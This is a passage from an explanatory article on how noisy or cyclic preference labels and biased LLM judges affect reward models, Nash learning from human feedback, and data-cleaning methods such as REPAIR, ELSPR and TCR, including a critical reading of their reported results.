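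Damaged labels also made best-of-N sampling less useful. Wu had reward models choose among up to 64 completions and scored the winners with the model trained on the original labels. With half the labels flipped, the reward model's choices scored no better than random picks. Its own scores for those choices still rose as N grew, because adding candidates can never lower the highest score. Developers therefore need a separate evaluator to tell whether selection is working.

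### Bias that more data does not remove

Suppose the shorter of two poems is better by 0.5 points, but the judge adds 1 point to the longer one. The judge will pick the longer poem 62% of the time. After 20 verdicts, a developer might still be unsure which poem the judge prefers, but a reward model trained on a million will almost certainly score the longer poem about 0.5 points higher. If the judge were unbiased but 20% of its verdicts were flipped at random, the reward model would still score the shorter poem higher, by about 0.3 points.

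This judge also violates Sun and colleagues' assumption, because it does worse than chance whenever the better poem is shorter and less than 1 point better. Collecting more of its verdicts won't help, and neither will checking them for cycles, since a fixed preference for length produces none.

Random noise may make such biases worse. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a completion's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. When the labels carry little information about quality, the reward model seems to rely on surface features instead.

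### Cycles as ties

Suppose the data contain equal numbers of the verdicts "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". The three score gaps, A − B, B − C and C − A, always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C give gaps of 1, 1 and −2, and a total loss of 0.31 + 0.31 + 2.13 = 2.75. Three equal scores give 3 × 0.69 = 2.08, which is the lowest possible loss. Training therefore moves the three scores toward the same value.

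Training on a cycle of three verdicts, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, gives the same result as training on three ties that each count as half a win. If g is the winner's reward minus the loser's, the loss for a win equals the loss for such a tie minus g/2. The gaps around a cycle add up to zero, so the g/2 terms cancel.

A reward model trained this way therefore gives all three poems the same score, whether the judge is certain of every verdict or sees no difference between the poems. This does little harm if the cycle is noise, because equal scores are a sensible response to contradictory evidence, but if the cycle reflects real preferences, the scores fail to represent them.

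### Majority preferences that no reward model fits

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that no reward model can avoid this loss. They require only that A score higher than B whenever a majority prefers A to B. The scores don't have to predict the size of the majority, so the result isn't limited to Bradley–Terry.

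If no pair splits the labelers evenly, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any scores that decrease from the top of the ranking to the bottom will work. Any longer cycle includes three outputs that form a cycle themselves, so checking triples is enough.

Condorcet's three readers show that a cycle is possible even when every reader is consistent. To estimate how often cycles arise, Liu, Long and colleagues assume that each labeler has a strict ranking of all n completions, drawn independently of the others. There are at least three labelers, and their number stays fixed as n grows. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. The probability of a cycle is then at least

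1 − c₁·exp(−c₂·n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast.

Three labelers can rank three completions in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. A longer list can be split into groups of three that don't overlap. If all rankings are equally likely, each group has an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle in the list is at least about 44% for 30 completions, 85% for 99 and 99.7% for 300.

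If all rankings were equally likely, no completion would tend to be better than another. The researchers therefore extend the result to the Luce model, in which every completion has a weight λ. A labeler picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses the next from those that remain in the same way, until all are ranked. If all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1.

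Under the Luce model, however, there is a reason not to worry about these particular cycles. A labeler ranks A above B with probability λA / (λA + λB), which is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a reward model with scores of ln λ describes the population's pairwise preferences exactly, and those preferences contain no cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel is an imperfect sample of the population. If three completions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a panel of three produces a majority cycle 1.1% of the time, and the rate falls towards zero as the panel grows.

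Condorcet's cycle is different because it persists in a population of any size that divides equally among the three rankings. The theorem about when a reward model exists applies fully to such populations, but the Luce result doesn't show how common they are.

The researchers acknowledge that labelers usually rank only a few completions and that developers stop training before it reaches the optimum. They also do not determine how much cycles harm a reward model. In the cycle studies, only a few percent of the judges' triples contained a cycle, so the harm may often be small.

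### Learning pairwise preferences directly

Liu, Long and colleagues study an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced. The developer trains a preference model that takes a prompt and two completions and returns the probability that one beats the other. The model doesn't score each completion separately, so it can represent a cycle.

Two language models then compete, each trained to write completions that beat the other's. The aim is to find the policy π, meaning the probabilities with which a model writes each completion, that solves

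max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%. If a policy guarantees 50%, no other policy beats it on average.

With Condorcet's three readers, the solution is to write each poem a third of the time. Against an opponent that always writes A, this policy wins 50% of the comparisons when it writes A, 33% when it writes B and 67% when it writes C, so it wins 50% overall. A policy that always wrote A would lose two thirds of its comparisons against one that always wrote C.

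The researchers prove that the solution is a single completion if and only if a majority prefers that completion to every other. Otherwise it mixes completions, which they present as a way to preserve minority preferences. Training on a reward model may lose those preferences if it settles on the highest-scoring completion. But the mixing comes from cycles and does not reflect disagreement in general. If 51% of readers prefer poem A to every other poem, the policy writes only A, no matter how strongly the other 49% object.

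The two approaches can also disagree when there is no cycle in the preferences. In one of the paper's examples, two labelers rank three completions in the order A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, so Nash learning chooses C. A wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and C wins six, so a Bradley–Terry reward model puts A first. The researchers prefer C because it is the majority's choice, although no labeler ranks A last.

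Noisy verdicts may cause more trouble for Nash learning than for a reward model. Suppose response A beats response B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 55%. The optimal policy under Nash learning writes A 18% of the time, B 9% and C 73%. If errors lower C's win rate against A from 55% to 49%, A beats both of the others and the policy writes only A. A reward model trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons would put A first with or without the errors.

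Comparing completions directly also takes a lot of computation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the computation needed to rank K completions with earlier pairwise models grows with K², while a reward model scores each completion only once. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) extends the search for an unbeaten policy to judges that use several criteria, where the verdicts under each criterion may form their own cycles.

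### Cleaning the data before training

Developers can instead try to remove the contradictions. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for this, called REPAIR. It ranks each prompt's completions by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and then generates new verdicts that all fit the ranking.

The researchers took 14,800 human comparisons of summaries, flipped 10% of them at random and applied REPAIR, which expanded the set to 30,900. They then trained Llama 3 8B as a judge on either the noisy or the refined set and tested it on 200 examples.

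| Training | Agreement with people | Groups of five without a cycle | Same choice after an order swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% |
| Noisy verdicts | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| Refined verdicts | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% |

The refined verdicts made the judge more consistent but no more accurate. The larger training set may explain part of the gain in consistency.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, also cleaned the training data of a judge. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare responses from 14 models in both orders, and counted a pair as a tie if the choice changed with the order. They then found groups in which a chain of wins or ties leads from every response to every other. In each group, they ranked the responses by how many others they beat or tied with, and dropped the verdicts that contradicted this ranking. This removed about 20% of the data.

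They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the full data, on the cleaned data and, as a control, on a random 80% of the data. The next table shows the share of responses that belong to an inconsistent group, averaged over five test sets with responses from seven other models.

| Judge | Responses in inconsistent groups |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max, which labelled the data | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 81.5% |
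| Trained on all the data | 59.9% |
| Trained on a random 80% | 60.1% |
| Trained on the cleaned data | 46.7% |

In the control, training on less data had no effect by itself, so the improvement comes from which verdicts the method drops. But the measure counts much more than cycles. The judge who sees five poems with values from 1 to 5 and notices only gaps larger than 1 will tie each poem with its neighbours. These ties connect all five poems, so the measure puts them all in an inconsistent group.

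The filter also keeps at most one of the two verdicts when swapping the order of the outputs changes the judge's choice, so some of the improvement may come from removing position bias. A better control would drop only the pairs where the choice changed and keep the cycles.

Agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 67.1% on average, improving for four of the five training sets and staying the same for the fifth. The paper gives no error bars, and with about 650 questions, the standard error of a single agreement rate is nearly 2 points. The difference is more precise than that because both judges were tested on the same questions, but the result is still weak evidence of a gain.

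### Dropping verdicts during reinforcement learning

REPAIR and ELSPR clean the data used to train judges. Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), from *Voting with the Graph* by Boyin Liu and colleagues, cleans the verdicts used to reward a language model during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes several completions and a judge compares every pair. TCR ranks the completions with a greedy algorithm, drops the verdicts that contradict the ranking, and sets each completion's reward to its wins minus its losses in the remaining verdicts.

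For the four goldfish poems, scoring each poem by its wins minus its losses would give B, C and D the same reward. If TCR drops "D beats B" to break their cycle, the rewards for A, B, C and D become 3, 0, −1 and −2. Training would then favour B over D, although the judge preferred D when it compared them.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and repeated each run five times. The baselines used separate scores, a ranking of the whole group, Elo ratings or plain win rates. The comparison with plain win rates is the most informative, because that baseline uses the same verdicts without dropping any. The intervals in the table come from the standard deviations over the five runs.

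| Model and benchmark | Win rates | TCR | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, Arena-Hard | 51.6 | 52.9 | 1.3 | −0.2 to 2.8 |
| 14B, MT-Bench, first turn | 7.58 | 8.06 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.63 |
| 14B, MT-Bench, second turn | 7.10 | 7.54 | 0.44 | 0.04 to 0.84 |
| 14B, WritingBench | 8.44 | 8.56 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| 8B, Arena-Hard | 51.9 | 52.5 | 0.6 | −0.7 to 1.9 |
| 8B, MT-Bench, first turn | 6.89 | 7.46 | 0.57 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
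| 8B, MT-Bench, second turn | 6.66 | 6.79 | 0.13 | −0.08 to 0.34 |
| 8B, WritingBench | 8.39 | 8.37 | −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.04 |

Only the first turn of MT-Bench shows a clear gain for both models. On that test, win rates were an unusually weak baseline for the 14B model. Training on separate scores reached 7.93, only 0.13 below TCR.

On Arena-Hard, neither gain is clearly different from zero by itself. But the researchers repeated the 14B comparison with four different judge prompts, and TCR beat win rates every time, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The average gain across these runs was 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.3, so a small real improvement is likely. The gain was smallest with the prompt that produced the fewest cycles, as we would expect if removing cycles caused the improvement.

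Another result makes that cause less certain. HodgeRank, a least-squares method, scored 52.5 on Arena-Hard without dropping any verdicts. When the judge compares every pair, each completion's HodgeRank score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of completions. The training algorithm rescales rewards within each group, so HodgeRank and win rates should give the same training signal, except perhaps for ties. Yet their results differed by 0.9 points, so chance or the treatment of ties can produce a difference nearly as large as TCR's gain.

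TCR also changes few rewards, because it drops nothing when a prompt's verdicts contain no cycle. With four completions per prompt, the judge produced cycles on only 6.7% of prompts, though larger groups of completions would produce more cycles.

TCR scored 52.5 on Arena-Hard with the 8B model, compared with 50.0 for training with a conventional reward model. Plain win rates scored 51.9 in the same setting, so most of the gain came from using the judge's pairwise verdicts, and the filter added only 0.6 points.

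### Noise or real disagreement

Filtering out cycles is justified only if they are mistakes. If Condorcet's three readers supplied the verdicts, dropping "C beats A" would leave the first reader's ranking, A, B, C. The other two readers both prefer C to A, but the reward model would be trained against their preference because the filter arbitrarily dropped that verdict. Chawla and colleagues similarly argue that language models' apparent contradictions may come from combining several coherent orders.

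Boyin Liu and colleagues accept that TCR may remove valid verdicts. They argue that cycles often mark unreliable judgments, so filtering helps in practice even when some of the assumptions fail.

They support this with a simulation in which verdicts follow a true order with random errors. In groups of 8 to 12 completions, 85% of the verdicts that the method dropped were mistakes, compared with 20% of all verdicts. This shows that the method works when cycles come from random errors, but not that real cycles do, because the simulation contains no other kind. The method is also less accurate in small groups. In a single cycle of three, every completion has one win and one loss, so the choice of which verdict to drop is arbitrary. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the dropped verdict is a mistake only about 37% of the time.

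The researchers also tried reversing a random verdict in each cycle instead of removing one. This scored 51.0 on Arena-Hard, against 51.6 with no filter. They take the lower score as evidence that cycles come from random uncertainty, but the difference is well within the error bars. Reversing verdicts at random would also lower the score if the cycles reflected real preferences, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

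For future versions, they suggest giving confident verdicts more weight, using several judges, and checking many prompts for the same kind of cycle. Until such checks exist, a cautious developer could give every completion in an unresolved cycle the same reward. A plain count of wins minus losses already gives B, C and D the same reward.
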